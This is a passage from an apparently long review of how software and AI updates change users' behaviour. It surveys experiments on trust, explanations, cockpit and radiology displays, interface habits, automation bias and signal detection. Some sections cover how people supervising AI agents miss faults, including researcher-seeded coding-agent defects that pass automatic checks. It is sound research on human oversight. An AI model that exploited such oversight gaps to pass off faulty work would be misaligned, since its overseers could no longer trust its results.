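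Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025), in *Assessing Policy Updates*, tested whether showing people an example of the change works better. In their experiment, 280 people trained a software agent to move around a board, collect coloured balls and avoid lava. The agent earned 4 points for a blue ball and 2 for a green one. It lost 2 points for a red ball, 3 for stepping into lava and 0.1 for every move. In each of five rounds, a participant watched the agent play and corrected its moves. The program then offered a different agent, choosing the one from a small ready-made set that agreed best with the corrections. The new agent was often better but sometimes worse.

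Most participants then watched the old and new agents play side by side and decided which to keep. Each saw them on either the board the participant had just been correcting, a random board, or the board where the two agents' scores differed most. The researchers had warned participants that updates could make the agent worse.

When an update made the agent worse on average across 18 different boards, people who had watched the familiar board rejected the update only 42.0% of the time, less often than the 50% expected from random guessing. People who had watched the board with the largest difference rejected it 72.7% of the time. Watching the familiar board helped people more only in predicting how the agents would do on that board. Participants were about equally satisfied with all the demonstrations, so a developer who only asked users whether a demonstration was helpful could easily choose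 the wrong one.

This experiment can't show how a notice compares with a silent update, because no group had a silent update. Another group saw only a text message that the agent had changed, but the people in it had to accept every update, so their agents' lower final scores partly reflect the lack of a choice. The method needs a reliable way to score both versions, because the software has to find the case where they differ most. That case can still mislead people if the new version does better there but worse almost everywhere else. For the readmission system, a developer could use past records to show the doctor some elderly patients whom the old release got right and the new one got wrong.

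Solomon and colleagues cite *Trust Development and Repair in AI-Assisted Decision-Making during Complementary Expertise* (Pareek, Velloso and Goncalves, 2024) for the finding that even a bare notice of an update can help restore trust after a system has failed. This is good for users if the update fixed the failure, but if it didn't, they may start relying on the system again too early. A test of a notice therefore has to measure whether people accept the system's right answers and reject its wrong ones, because trust could rise whether or not the failure was fixed.

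### Switching between language models

Evidence about language models comes from people who chose to switch models. Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026), in *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, analysed about 140,000 conversations from a public chat service whose users had agreed to share them. The service offered OpenAI's GPT-3.5 from April 2023 and added GPT-4 that October, with the same interface for both. The researchers studied how people phrased their requests, ignoring the subject matter. In "please help me write a poem", for example, they would separate the polite request for help from the poem. Most people settled on a few phrasings within three to five conversations and kept reusing them.

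The researchers measured how much people's phrasing varied between conversations, on a scale where zero means identical, for 246 people who moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. A person's last few GPT-3.5 conversations showed close to zero variation. Their first few GPT-4 conversations typically differed from those by 0.1 to 0.2, about as much as a beginner's first attempts differ from one another. People with settled habits apparently started to experiment again. In the face-recognition experiment, people who only suspected a change hardly altered what they did. The GPT-4 users knew they had picked a new model, which could explain the difference.

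Another possible explanation is that people may have tried GPT-4 because they had a new kind of task, which might need different wording. Zhu and colleagues didn't compare the switchers with people who stayed on GPT-3.5 over the same months. They measured wording, not success, so the experimenting could have been a useful adjustment to a better model or wasted effort because the old phrasings no longer worked as well.

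An experiment could separate these possibilities by giving everyone the same tasks and choosing at random who switches. Asking people throughout what they expect of the model would also help. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) asked 240 people about their expectations as they used a system whose model didn't change. They worked on grammar, travel planning and questions about images. In each trial they decided whether to rely on the AI's recommendation, learned whether it was correct, and then reported how likely they thought the AI was to be right in future. If a tester used the same procedure but changed the model partway through, the number of trials before people's expectations matched the new accuracy would directly measure how long the old mental model lasts.

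## Experiments in which only the display changes

An update can change how people act on a system's recommendations without changing the recommendations. To measure this effect, researchers keep the system's output the same and change only the display.

### New explanations for the same predictions

Wang and Yin (2023), in *Watch Out for Updates*, changed only the explanations that came with an AI system's predictions. In one experiment, people judged whether a mushroom was poisonous, which few people know how to do. In two others, they predicted whether a borrower would fail to repay a loan, a task where most people have some idea of what matters. After excluding inattentive participants, the mushroom experiment had 361 people and the loan experiments had 394 and 412.

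For each of 30 cases, participants made their own prediction, saw the AI's prediction and the two facts that contributed most to it, and then made a final decision. They never found out which answers were right. After 15 cases, the researchers announced an update to the model. In the remaining 15 cases, everyone saw the same predictions, which the old model would have made too, and only the explanations differed between groups. One group saw the two facts the old model would have given, another usually saw one new fact, and a third usually saw two.

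In one loan experiment, the new explanations made more sense than the old ones. The old model's explanations mentioned things like the borrower's home state and the month she opened her first credit account, while the new ones mentioned her income or credit score. The other loan experiment did the reverse.

People noticed that the explanations had changed mainly if they had learned how the old model worked. Those who had not formed a mental model of it had nothing to compare the new explanations with. Just before the update, the researchers asked three questions about the old model's predictions, and only 330 of the 1,167 participants answered all three correctly. In the mushroom experiment and one of the loan experiments, there was no reliable sign that the other participants noticed the change.

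The table shows how the loan participants with the most changed explanations differed from those whose explanations stayed the same. The figures are in standard deviations.

| Change after the update | New explanations made more sense | New explanations made less sense |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with the model | +0.378 | −0.385 |
| Self-reported trust | +0.266 | −0.203 |
| How often people followed the advice | No reliable effect | No reliable effect |

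The evidence is stronger for satisfaction than for trust, because the confidence intervals for both trust figures just include zero. Among people who answered all three questions correctly, the effects were larger and the trust intervals excluded zero. On the mushroom task, neither trust nor satisfaction changed reliably, probably because people couldn't tell whether the new explanations were better.

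The loan participants seem to have used the explanations to judge whether the model was competent, since nobody told them which predictions were right. In all three experiments, people who thought the explanations had changed more also tended to believe the new model was more accurate. Wang and Yin suspect that people expect a new version of anything to be better than the last.

A developer who surveyed these users would have concluded that one loan update succeeded and the other failed, even though people followed the advice about as often after both. Satisfaction is therefore a poor guide to how people use a system. Solomon and colleagues' results on demonstrations of updates are consistent with this.

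How often people follow advice doesn't measure their performance either. In the mushroom experiment, the AI was right in 12 of the 15 cases after the update. Someone who accepted those 12 answers and rejected the three wrong ones would get all 15 cases right. Someone who accepted nine right answers and all three wrong ones would get only nine right. Both would have agreed with the AI 12 times. The explanations could therefore have changed which advice people followed without changing how often they followed it. Wang and Yin leave open whether the explanations helped people match their trust to the AI's accuracy.

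Wang and Yin made the explanations simple and the changes obvious, so they expect subtler changes to have even less effect on how often people follow advice. That seems reasonable for similar tasks. But participants had to make their own prediction before they saw the AI's, which may have made them rely on it less than a busy user would. Wang and Yin also warn that the results may not hold for experts or high-stakes decisions.

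### Telling pilots what is wrong or what to do

Wang and Yin's explanations accompanied a prediction that all participants could see. A display can have a larger effect if it changes which part of the decision users have to make themselves.

In *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, Sarter and Schroeder (2001) tested two displays for a system that detects ice on an aircraft. A status display showed the pilot where the ice was but left the response to her, while a command display told her what to do. Ice can form on the wings or on the tailplane, the small horizontal wing at the tail. Pilots usually recover from a stalled wing by lowering the nose and from a stalled tailplane by raising it, so responding to the wrong problem can make things worse.

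Pilots need help with this diagnosis. Bragg, Basar and colleagues (2002), who described the wider project, report that 93% of 386 regional airline pilots surveyed relied mainly on sight to detect ice. But a pilot can't always see the tailplane, especially at night.

In the experiment, 27 commercial pilots each flew 20 approaches in a simulator that reproduced how an iced aircraft moves and shakes. Eight approaches had ice on the wings, eight had ice on the tailplane and four had no ice. Nine pilots had the status display, nine had the command display and nine had neither. The displays were right 70% of the time.

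Pilots with either display handled icing better than pilots without one when the information was right, but worse when it was wrong. Wrong information was especially harmful with the command display and in types of icing the pilots didn't know well.

A likely explanation is that the command display removed the step in which a pilot could have caught the mistake. If a status display shows ice on the wing, she still has to decide how to respond, and while deciding she may notice that the aircraft isn't behaving as it would with an iced wing. A command lets her act without making that comparison. In unfamiliar icing, she also knows less about how the aircraft should feel, so she has less to check the display against.

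Sarter and Schroeder conclude that status displays may be the better choice in high-risk work unless the system is perfectly reliable. Bragg and colleagues make an exception for emergencies. A pilot whose aircraft is stalling may need an instruction immediately, and the time saved could justify an occasional wrong instruction.

The choice also depends on how often the system is right. Suppose a display improves performance by g points when the system is right and lowers it by l points when the system is wrong. If the system is right in a share r of cases, the average effect is

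r × g − (1 − r) × l.

In an invented example, a status display raises performance by 10 points when the AI's output is right (g) and lowers it by 10 when the output is wrong (l). For a command display, g is 15 and l is 40. At 70% reliability, the status display improves average performance by 4 points and the command display lowers it by 1.5. At 95%, the command display is better, with a gain of 12.25 points compared with 9 for the status display. A test that used only right output would measure only g, so the command display would look better at both reliability levels.

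An update to the model can therefore make a different display the better choice even if nobody changes the current one. A developer also can't assume that l stays the same, because pilots who rarely see a mistake may check less. An average is a poor basis for this decision if a single wrong response can cause a crash.

The groups were small, and each pilot used only one type of display, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if pilots who were used to interpreting a status display received a command display in an update.

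### Showing how confident the system is

Knowing that a system is correct 70% of the time doesn't help a pilot decide whether it is correct at a given moment. In *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, McGuirl and Sarter (2006) tested whether pilots do better when they can see the system's current confidence. Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator with a neural-network decision aid for icing. All of them knew the aid's overall reliability, and half also saw its confidence, which the display updated continually.

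The pilots who saw the updated confidence had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice. McGuirl and Sarter argue that an overall figure doesn't equip people well to decide in each case whether to follow the advice. With a changing figure, a pilot can see when to check the other evidence more carefully, so she doesn't have to learn the whole error boundary through experience.

A confidence display only works if the system is wrong more often when its confidence is low. Users also have to learn what the numbers mean in practice, and an update can change that without changing the display. Suppose the old release was right 90% of the time when it showed "90% confident", while the new release is right only 75% of the time when it shows the same figure. A user who always accepts advice marked "90%" would then accept a wrong answer one time in four instead of one time in ten. The new release could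 still be more accurate overall if it did better when it showed less confidence. A test of a confidence display therefore needs some cases in which the system is confident and wrong.

### The same wrong results, shown to radiologists in different ways

Pilots close to a stall have little time to think, but Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023) found in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* that wrong output also misled radiologists who were reading X-rays outside an emergency. The radiologists looked at the same 90 chest X-rays in four sessions at least a month apart. Half came from patients with lung cancer. For each X-ray, they decided whether the patient needed a follow-up CT scan and rated their own confidence.

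The radiologists worked without AI in the first session. In the other three, they thought they were testing different AI programs, but one of the researchers had chosen all the results, which were the same each time. Of these results, 78 were right and 12 were wrong. Four of the wrong results marked a cancer as "normal" and eight marked a healthy patient as "abnormal".

Only the presentation differed. In one session, the radiologists believed that the AI's results would stay in the patient's file, and in another, that they would not. In the last, they again believed that the results would stay, and a box outlined the suspicious area whenever the AI's result was "abnormal". The table shows how often they made a wrong decision in the 12 cases where the AI was wrong.

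| Presentation | Cancers without a follow-up | Healthy patients with a follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2.7% | 51.4% |
| Result kept on file, no box | 33.0% | 86.0% |
| Result not kept, no box | 26.7% | 80.5% |
| Result kept on file, box | 20.7% | 80.5% |

Wrong AI results made the radiologists miss many more cancers, no matter how the results were displayed. When the AI was right, the radiologists were more accurate with it than without it in all three AI sessions. A test that included only correct results would have made every presentation look beneficial.

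The radiologists made many more mistakes, but their confidence hardly changed, so asking them how sure they were would not have revealed the problem. In the loan experiments, by contrast, Wang and Yin's participants felt differently about the model but followed it no more or less often.

Keeping the result on file significantly increased unnecessary follow-ups. It also appeared to increase missed cancers, but that difference could have been due to chance. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that radiologists are less willing to disagree with the AI if there will be a record of it. If so, they treat "abnormal" partly as an instruction, since ignoring it could look bad later. The picture on the screen was the same in both sessions, so even an update that only changes what a hospital stores could affect doctors' decisions.

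The effect of the box is harder to interpret. Missed cancers fell from 33.0% to 20.7% in the session with boxes, but the AI's result for those X-rays was "normal", so they had no box. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that the boxes on other X-rays saved effort, leaving the radiologists more attention for those without one. But the session with boxes always came last, when the radiologists had already seen every X-ray three times. Although the sessions were months apart, some of the improvement could have come from familiarity.

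The comparisons between presentations also depend on very few decisions. The researchers analysed five radiologists after excluding a sixth who had seen through the cover story. Four missed cancers and five radiologists make 20 decisions per session, so the apparent benefit of the box is two or three decisions. The harm from wrong results is much larger and doesn't depend on one presentation. I would treat that harm as the main finding and the ranking of the presentations as a reason for a larger study.

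### Moved and renamed controls

People who use the same screen every day stop reading parts of it. If "Cancel" has always been on the left, a user who wants to cancel moves her hand left before she has looked at the word. This saves time, but if an update puts "OK" there, she may confirm an action she meant to cancel.

Garaialde, Bowers and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying the Impact of Making and Breaking Interface Habits*, measured how much such a habit helps. In their laboratory experiment, 19 people saw a picture of one of two objects and pressed the left or right arrow key to show which side of the screen had the correct name. In the first 80 trials, the names switched sides at random. In the next 80 they stayed in place, so that "lion", for example, was always on the left. In the last 80 they switched at random again. Nobody told the participants about these changes.

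| Position of the names | Mean response time | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 1,158 ms | 6.2% |
| Fixed | 722 ms | 2.4% |
| Random again | 1,184 ms | 7.6% |

While the names stayed in place, people could respond to the picture without reading them. When the names started to move again, people lost all the speed they had gained and made about three times as many mistakes. In a second study, 18 people responded to smartphone notifications over 22 days. They also became faster while the layout stayed the same and lost much of the benefit when it changed.

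A new layout can harm an experienced user in two ways. She can lose the benefit of her habit, which puts her back where a beginner starts. Her habit can also make her do worse than a beginner, because she keeps reaching for the old position. Psychologists call this second effect negative transfer, and *Interface changes causing accidents* (Besnard and Cacitti, 2005) examines it as a possible cause of accidents. The laboratory results clearly show lost benefits but give little evidence of negative transfer. In the last phase, people were only 26 milliseconds slower than at the start and made slightly more mistakes. One might have expected them to be faster after 160 trials of practice, but they may also have been tired.

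The experiment also can't show how people recover from a change, because Garaialde and colleagues kept moving the names, which left no new layout to learn. An ordinary update moves a button once and leaves it there, so users can form a new habit. To measure recovery, a tester would have to keep the new layout fixed and count how many uses it takes for speed and accuracy to return to their old levels.

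Still, the figures allow a rough estimate of how much a new layout would set a user back. Response times in this kind of task usually level off after about 80 trials. If a user took 80 choices to learn the layout and did as badly throughout as the participants in the last phase, she would lose about 37 seconds and make about four extra mistakes. The lost time hardly matters, but the mistakes might, depending on what the wrong button does. An unread message is easy to find again, but a nurse may not be able to undo a dose.

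Renaming a control could cause a different problem. People who press a button by its position may not notice that it has a new name. This is harmless if the button still does the same thing, but if the developer renamed it because it now does something else, they will trigger the new function out of habit. This prediction follows from the mechanism, but the laboratory experiment did not test it, because it moved names without changing them.

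There is less evidence from outside the laboratory. Pennings, Landman and Groen, in *Factors Related to Negative Transfer of Training in Safety-Critical Professions*, note that there are few studies of negative transfer and that many took place in unrealistic settings. *The cognitive costs of upgrades* reviews several studies in which users disliked upgrades because the interface had changed, and attributes the costs partly to negative transfer. Some people respond by not upgrading, which can leave them with security flaws that the new version fixes. A test of a new layout will miss these people if it includes only those who have agreed to use it.

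## Experiments on noticing and correcting faults

The harm from new errors after an update depends on how many of them users catch. For example, a nurse who presses the wrong button can still prevent harm if she notices the wrong dose on the screen and corrects it in time. Researchers have studied error detection in pilots, drivers and radiologists, and more recently in people who supervise AI agents.

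### From a fault to a safe state

To correct a fault, a person has to notice that something is wrong, identify what it is, act on it, and restore a safe or correct state. *Identifying Black Swans in NextGen* (Wickens, Hooey and colleagues, 2009), a review of flight-simulator studies, calls the first three steps noticing, diagnosing and responding. Restoring a safe state is a separate step because an action can fail, as when a driver grabs the wheel in time but then steers into a barrier.

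Each step has a success rate among the cases that got through the step before it. Suppose users notice 80% of faults, identify 90% of those they notice, act on 90% of those they identify, and restore a correct state in 95% of the cases where they act. The share of faults they correct is then

0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.95 ≈ 0.62.

Users do fairly well at every step, but 38% of the faults still go uncorrected. If an update lowered the noticing rate from 0.8 to 0.6, the share of faults corrected would fall to 0.46, and no improvement in the later steps could raise it above 0.6.

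The total doesn't show which step failed, so a tester has to record each step. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) watched 12 employees of a large technology company use Magentic-UI, an AI agent that operates a web browser. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three people noticed, but none of them got the right answer. Another participant noticed that the agent wasn't using the aquarium's official website but decided to trust it anyway. A test that measured only noticing would have counted all four people as successes.

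### Seeded faults and people who expect them

A researcher who seeds faults knows where each one is and how participants should respond, and can show every participant the same fault. When testing an update, an offline comparison of the old and new releases is a good source of faults to seed, since any new errors it finds are ones that users could encounter after the release.

The main problem with this method is that participants may expect faults and look harder for them than they would at work. The review by Wickens and colleagues gives some idea of how much this matters. It pools 25 simulator studies of unexpected events, such as another aircraft moving onto the runway or a warning light coming on in the cockpit. Pilots missed 32% of these events. For events visible through the window, they missed 50% when the event was the first surprise of the experiment and 23% when it came later.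 If a tester seeded several faults per person and averaged the results, most of the data would come from people who already knew that something could go wrong.

Inside the cockpit, pilots missed 41% of events whether or not they had already encountered one. Wickens and colleagues found this surprising and suspect that other differences between the studies hid the effect of expectation. Such differences could also have exaggerated the effect outside the window. Many studies of first surprises used a "highway in the sky", a display that shows the planned flight path and draws the pilot's eyes down to the instruments. Pilots missed 55% of first surprises outside the window with this display and 33% without it. Expectation alone therefore probably does not explain the whole gap between 50% and 23% outside the window.

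Hooey, Wickens and colleagues (2009) found in *Predicting the Unpredictable* that several advanced cockpit displays made pilots worse at detecting unexpected events. A display added in an update could have this effect even if it helps with ordinary flying, and a test without unexpected events would miss the problem.

Testers can reduce the problem of participants expecting faults by using first-exposure trials, which count only each person's response to the first seeded fault they meet. These trials need many participants because each person provides only one observation. Testers also can't compare the same people's responses across both releases, because someone who has met a fault in the old release will be more alert to faults in the new one. Everyone can still learn the old release, but testers must then divide them into two groups, one for each release, before anyone meets a fault.

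Wickens and colleagues also tested a way to estimate missed events without pilots. Their computer model simulates an eye that looks at two places per second and favours places that stand out, matter to the task or often change. If the eye doesn't reach the event within 7.5 seconds, the model counts a miss. For all six conditions, it predicted miss rates within 14 percentage points of the pilots' rates. A developer could use such a model to reject poor layouts before recruiting anyone. But the model covers only noticing, and the researchers chose the 7.5-second limit partly because it best fitted these results.

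### Watching a system that usually works

People's attention also changes during a session. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 40 people use a flight simulator on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. The participants steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated routine checked for malfunctions, and they had to catch any it missed. The routine's reliability stayed either high or low for some participants and alternated between low and high every 10 minutes for others.

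After about 20 minutes, people using an automated routine with constant reliability were substantially worse at catching its failures than people using one with variable reliability. Parasuraman and colleagues attribute this to complacency. When monitoring was their only task, people caught failures very efficiently, whether the routine's reliability was constant or variable.

A ten-minute test in which people only check a system's output would therefore probably make them look far more watchful than they are at work. The doctor in the readmission example also has patients to see, and after a few hundred predictions she is no longer watching for errors. The experiment also suggests that a steadier system may be harder to supervise. If an update spread failures more evenly without making them rarer, users might monitor the system less closely.

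### Taking control of an automated car

When an automated car reaches a situation it can't handle, the driver has to respond within seconds. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants, nearly all of them in simulators. They defined take-over time as the time from a critical event or the car's take-over request until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. The average was 2.72 seconds, in which a car at 108 km/h travels about 82 metres.

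Drivers responded 1.00 second faster the second time they had to take over from the automation than the first time, so the car travelled 30 metres less before they responded. By then they had learned that the automation could fail and had also practised taking over, so the figure doesn't show how much of the improvement came from expecting a failure. Holding a device such as a phone added 1.33 seconds to the response time.

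Alerts helped, but it is unclear how much. In Zhang and colleagues' within-study comparisons, drivers took over 0.58 seconds sooner when the car asked them to. *Systematic review and meta analysis of take over time*, which covers 51 studies, associates alerts with a much larger reduction of 64.7%. When the car asks for help in a test, the driver has much less to notice unaided. A system that makes a new error usually gives no such warning because it has not detected the error.

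A slower response isn't always worse. Drivers took 1.35 seconds longer when they had more time available, and some may have used it to look around first. The longest average in the review, 19.79 seconds, came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown. In *Transition from automated to manual driving*, Martens and Zhang (2020) point out that the review measured how quickly people took over, not how well. They also warn that an average hides the unusually slow drivers, who are the ones likely to crash. Conditions with longer average times also had a wider spread, so an update that adds half a second to the average could add much more for the slowest drivers. Testers need to report those drivers separately and record whether the car ended up in a safe position.

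### Radiologists with wrong suggestions

Bernstein and colleagues found that radiologists missed many more cancers on chest X-rays when an AI system labelled the X-rays normal. Research on mammograms shows that experience only partly protects against such errors.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for reporting breast images, with suggestions that were sometimes wrong, according to Health Imaging's *How 'mindlessly' following AI guidance impacts radiologist performance*. Inexperienced radiologists chose the right category almost 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and less than 20% of the time when it was wrong, according to Inside Precision Medicine. For the most experienced group, who averaged more than 15 years of practice, the figure fell from 82% to 45.5%. Moderately experienced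 radiologists chose the right category 24.8% of the time when the suggestion was wrong, as Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias, and Mammography Assessment* reports. These figures compare right suggestions with wrong ones, so they don't show how well the radiologists would have done alone.

In a press release from the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), Dratsch proposed remedies that include showing users the probability of each output and making them feel accountable for their own decisions. But accountability could backfire. In a study by Bernstein and colleagues, radiologists ordered more unnecessary follow-ups when they believed the AI's result would stay on file.

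AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a pilot study led by Yan Chen at the University of Nottingham. Ten readers looked at mammograms without help, then again six weeks later with a commercial AI tool that marked suspicious areas. The researchers analysed 60 cases, including 14 cancers that the tool had missed. The readers' median sensitivity on those 14 cancers (the share they caught) fell from 71% without the tool to 39% with it.

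Eye-tracking cameras showed that readers also looked at these images slightly less actively. Their fixation rate fell by about 6%, from 0.47 to 0.44 per second, while sensitivity fell by almost half. Some readers may therefore have looked at the cancer and decided to ignore it, which would be a failure to identify the problem. The unaided round always came first, so the order of the rounds could also explain some of the change.

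### People who supervise AI agents

An agent often hands over finished work after many steps that its user hasn't followed. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people with at least basic knowledge of Python to complete six tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code had a silent defect, meaning that it passed the automatic checks but broke one of the requirements. Participants corrected only 28 of 71 silent defects (39%), even though the researchers had told them that the checks covered only basic functionality.

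In one task, the agent wrote code to add up a customer's charges, but the code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. A test with a charge and an equal refund would have revealed this, because the balance should have been zero, but running the supplied example again might not have.

The researchers used logs and recordings to trace how far participants got with each defect.

| Stage | Cases | Share of the previous stage |
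|---|---|---|
| The code had a silent defect | 71 | – |
| The participant checked a relevant requirement | 40 | 56% |
| The check produced evidence of the defect | 35 | 88% |
| The participant recognised the defect | 30 | 86% |
| The participant corrected it | 26 | 87% |

Participants corrected two more defects by other routes. They failed far more often at the first step, deciding what to check, than at any later step. In 65 of the 71 cases they did some checking beyond the required tests, but often they only reran the same example or asked the agent to check its own work. The number of checks people make would therefore be a poor measure of how well they supervise.

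Asking participants how sure they were wouldn't have helped identify the uncorrected defects either. In 34 of the 43 cases where a defect went uncorrected, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Eye movements and heart measurements didn't reliably distinguish success from failure, but time did. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it, though some of the extra time must have gone into repairing the code.

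Programming skill seemed to help. Beginners corrected 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. Correction rates also varied widely by task, from 8% on one to 75% on another. If a tester seeded easier faults in the new release than in the old one, users could appear to have become much better supervisors.

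After the first three tasks, the researchers showed participants how their solutions had performed, and the correction rate then rose from 28% to 51%. Participants were no more likely to do extra checks, but they recognised more of the defects. They may have learned how to check, but some had also become suspicious. One participant, who had failed a task despite feeling confident, concluded that "there might be a trap in the questions". The 28% rate is therefore probably closer to an unsuspecting user's.

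Suspicion may also fade quickly. In some of each participant's tasks, the agent's code visibly failed the automatic checks. Participants corrected 12 of the 24 silent defects that came directly after one of these failures, but only 1 of 11 when the agent had done one task correctly in between. Only six people contributed to the second figure, so Dissanayake and colleagues treat this result as suggestive.

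#### Does a better display help?

After watching people use Magentic-UI, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tried different ways of showing what the agent had done. In an exploratory study, people rejected 39% of wrong answers when shown a flowchart of the agent's steps and 65% when shown a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Those who accepted wrong answers often said the process had looked reasonable. The displays came with different tasks, however, so the tasks could explain some of the difference.

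The researchers then built an interface around the list and linked each item to the evidence for it. Twelve new participants each judged eight finished answers, four with this interface and four with the ordinary record of the agent's steps. Half of the answers were wrong. Accuracy was 77.1% with the new interface and 72.9% with the ordinary record. The detailed results imply that participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with either one, so the small gain came entirely from accepting more of the right answers.

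When people caught a wrong answer, they took an average of 230 seconds with the new interface and 271 with the ordinary record. When they accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.82 out of 7 with the new interface and 3.64 with the ordinary record. Green check marks may have contributed to this, because the interface showed one whenever the agent's record listed a requirement as met, even if it wasn't. With so few participants, the time saving could be due to chance, and the evidence for the rise in confidence is only slightly stronger. Still, a team that measured only speed and confidence would probably have released this interface as an improvement.

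#### Errors outside a controlled test

Natural errors are harder to count because nobody knows how many occurred. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) describes three scientific experiments that a person ran with a team of AI agents. The person caught 12%, 12% and 26% of the errors that the subordinate agents introduced. The lead agent and other agents found many of the rest in code and logs. The person was more useful for spotting results that made no scientific sense. In one case, the person noticed that the measurements stayed on a grid of 0.05 mm although the settings allowed steps of 0.01 mm, which led an agent to correct the program. The count excludes errors that nobody found, so the person's true share may have been lower.

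In *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), 73 people who use agents judged the more severe kinds of failure to be harder to notice. People who had already experienced a particular failure found it more noticeable. These are opinions, not measured catch rates, but they suggest that a test should include serious faults of a kind that users haven't met before, since an update can introduce such faults.

### Missing faults or hesitating to report them

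The share of faults that users report can mislead, because someone who reports every case as faulty will catch every fault. A test therefore also needs cases without faults, to measure the rate of false alarms. Signal detection theory uses both rates to measure separately how well people distinguish faulty cases from sound ones and how readily they report a fault.

Let H be the share of seeded faults that users report and F the share of sound cases that they wrongly report. The function z converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve, so that z(0.5) = 0 and z(0.9) ≈ 1.282. Discrimination, written d′, and the criterion, written c, are

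d′ = z(H) − z(F) and

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] ÷ 2.

A higher d′ means users are better at telling faulty cases from sound ones, and a d′ of zero means they can't tell them apart. A positive c means users are reluctant to report a fault, and a negative c means they report faults readily.

Suppose a tester gives users 40 cases with seeded faults and 60 sound cases on each release.

| Measure | Old release | New release |
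|---|---|---|
| Faults reported | 36 of 40 (H = 0.90) | 28 of 40 (H = 0.70) |
| False alarms | 6 of 60 (F = 0.10) | 3 of 60 (F = 0.05) |
| d′ | 1.282 + 1.282 ≈ 2.56 | 0.524 + 1.645 ≈ 2.17 |
| c | 0 | 0.56 |

On the new release, users are worse at telling faults from correct behavior and less ready to report them. Their lower readiness to report accounts for most of the drop in reported faults. If d′ had stayed at 2.56 and only c had risen to 0.56, users would have reported about 31 of the 40 faults. Poorer discrimination explains the further drop to 28.

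The change in d′ is also less certain than the change in c. Assuming every judgement is independent, the difference in d′ is 0.39 with a standard error of about 0.49, so chance could easily produce it. The difference in c is 0.56 with a standard error of about 0.24, which is much harder to attribute to chance. The developer would have good evidence that users had become more reluctant, but would need more data to conclude that they had become worse at telling good output from bad.

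The two problems have different causes and remedies. An update that hides the evidence behind a recommendation would probably lower d′, and the developer could fix this by showing the evidence again. An update that makes users fill in a form whenever they disagree with the system would probably raise c. Showing more evidence wouldn't help much in that case, because users already know that something is wrong.

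The mammography results from Nottingham may reflect a higher criterion, meaning that readers had become less willing to call any patient back. They caught fewer of the cancers that the tool had missed, but they also raised fewer false alarms on the healthy patients it had wrongly flagged. The share of those patients they correctly judged healthy (their specificity) rose from 21% to 39%. Automation bias alone would have produced more false alarms in this group, because the tool had flagged these patients as suspicious. It would be wrong to calculate d′ from these figures, though, because the cancers and the healthy patients came from groups chosen for different mistakes by the tool.

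The calculation also has limits in simpler tests. It assumes that the evidence varies equally for faulty and sound cases, and it breaks down if users report all the faults or make no false alarms, because z is then infinite. It measures only whether people report a fault, so the tester still has to record whether they identify it correctly and fix it.

### Rare faults and planted images

In the example, 40% of the cases contained a fault. Suppose that in real use only 1% do, and that users keep reporting 90% of faults and 10% of sound cases, as they did on the old release. Out of 1,000 cases, they would correctly report 9 faults and raise 99 false alarms, so only one report in 12 would be right. Users who had to investigate every report would probably start to report fewer cases, and would then miss more of the real faults.

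In laboratory experiments on visual search, people similarly miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, largely because they become less ready to report one. A test with many seeded faults will therefore tend to overestimate how many faults users catch at work. Making the faults rarer brings the test closer to real conditions, but collecting enough responses then takes much longer.

Airport security staff face an extreme version of this problem, because few of them ever see a real bomb in a passenger's bag. Many airports use software called threat image projection, which inserts pictures of weapons or explosives into X-ray images of real luggage. The screener presses a button when she sees a threat, and the software then shows whether it had planted the image. It also alerts her if she misses a planted one. Managers can measure how many she catches during ordinary shifts, and she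 gets practice at recognising threats she would otherwise almost never see.

Screeners know about the planted images, which also make threats more common than they would otherwise be. The catch rate therefore measures how people perform when they expect to be tested. This matters less at an airport that plants images all the time, because screeners still expect a test when a real weapon arrives. It matters more for a single test before an update, because the extra suspicion the test creates may disappear soon after the release.

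A hospital could copy the airport method by occasionally showing the doctor a deliberately wrong readmission prediction. Missing a planted weapon hurts nobody because the weapon isn't really in the bag, but a wrong prediction about a real patient could keep her out of the support programme unless the software corrected it before the doctor's decision took effect.

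## Reports from cars, aircraft and hospitals whose software changed

Accident reports, recall files and hospital logs describe faults that arose in real use rather than ones planted by experimenters. Many of the people involved had used the system for months or years, and some died when it failed. No experiment can match those stakes or that length of exposure. But the records have no control group, so they can't show how people would have done without the change. Reporting is also uneven. Investigators reconstruct a fatal crash second by second, but a driver who corrects a strange manoeuvre may not tell anyone, and a doctor can't report a missing alert if she doesn't know it should have appeared.

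Such records are therefore better evidence of how an update can go wrong than of how often it does. They rarely identify a user test that would have caught the fault, so every such test suggested below is an inference made in hindsight.

### Cars that change by download

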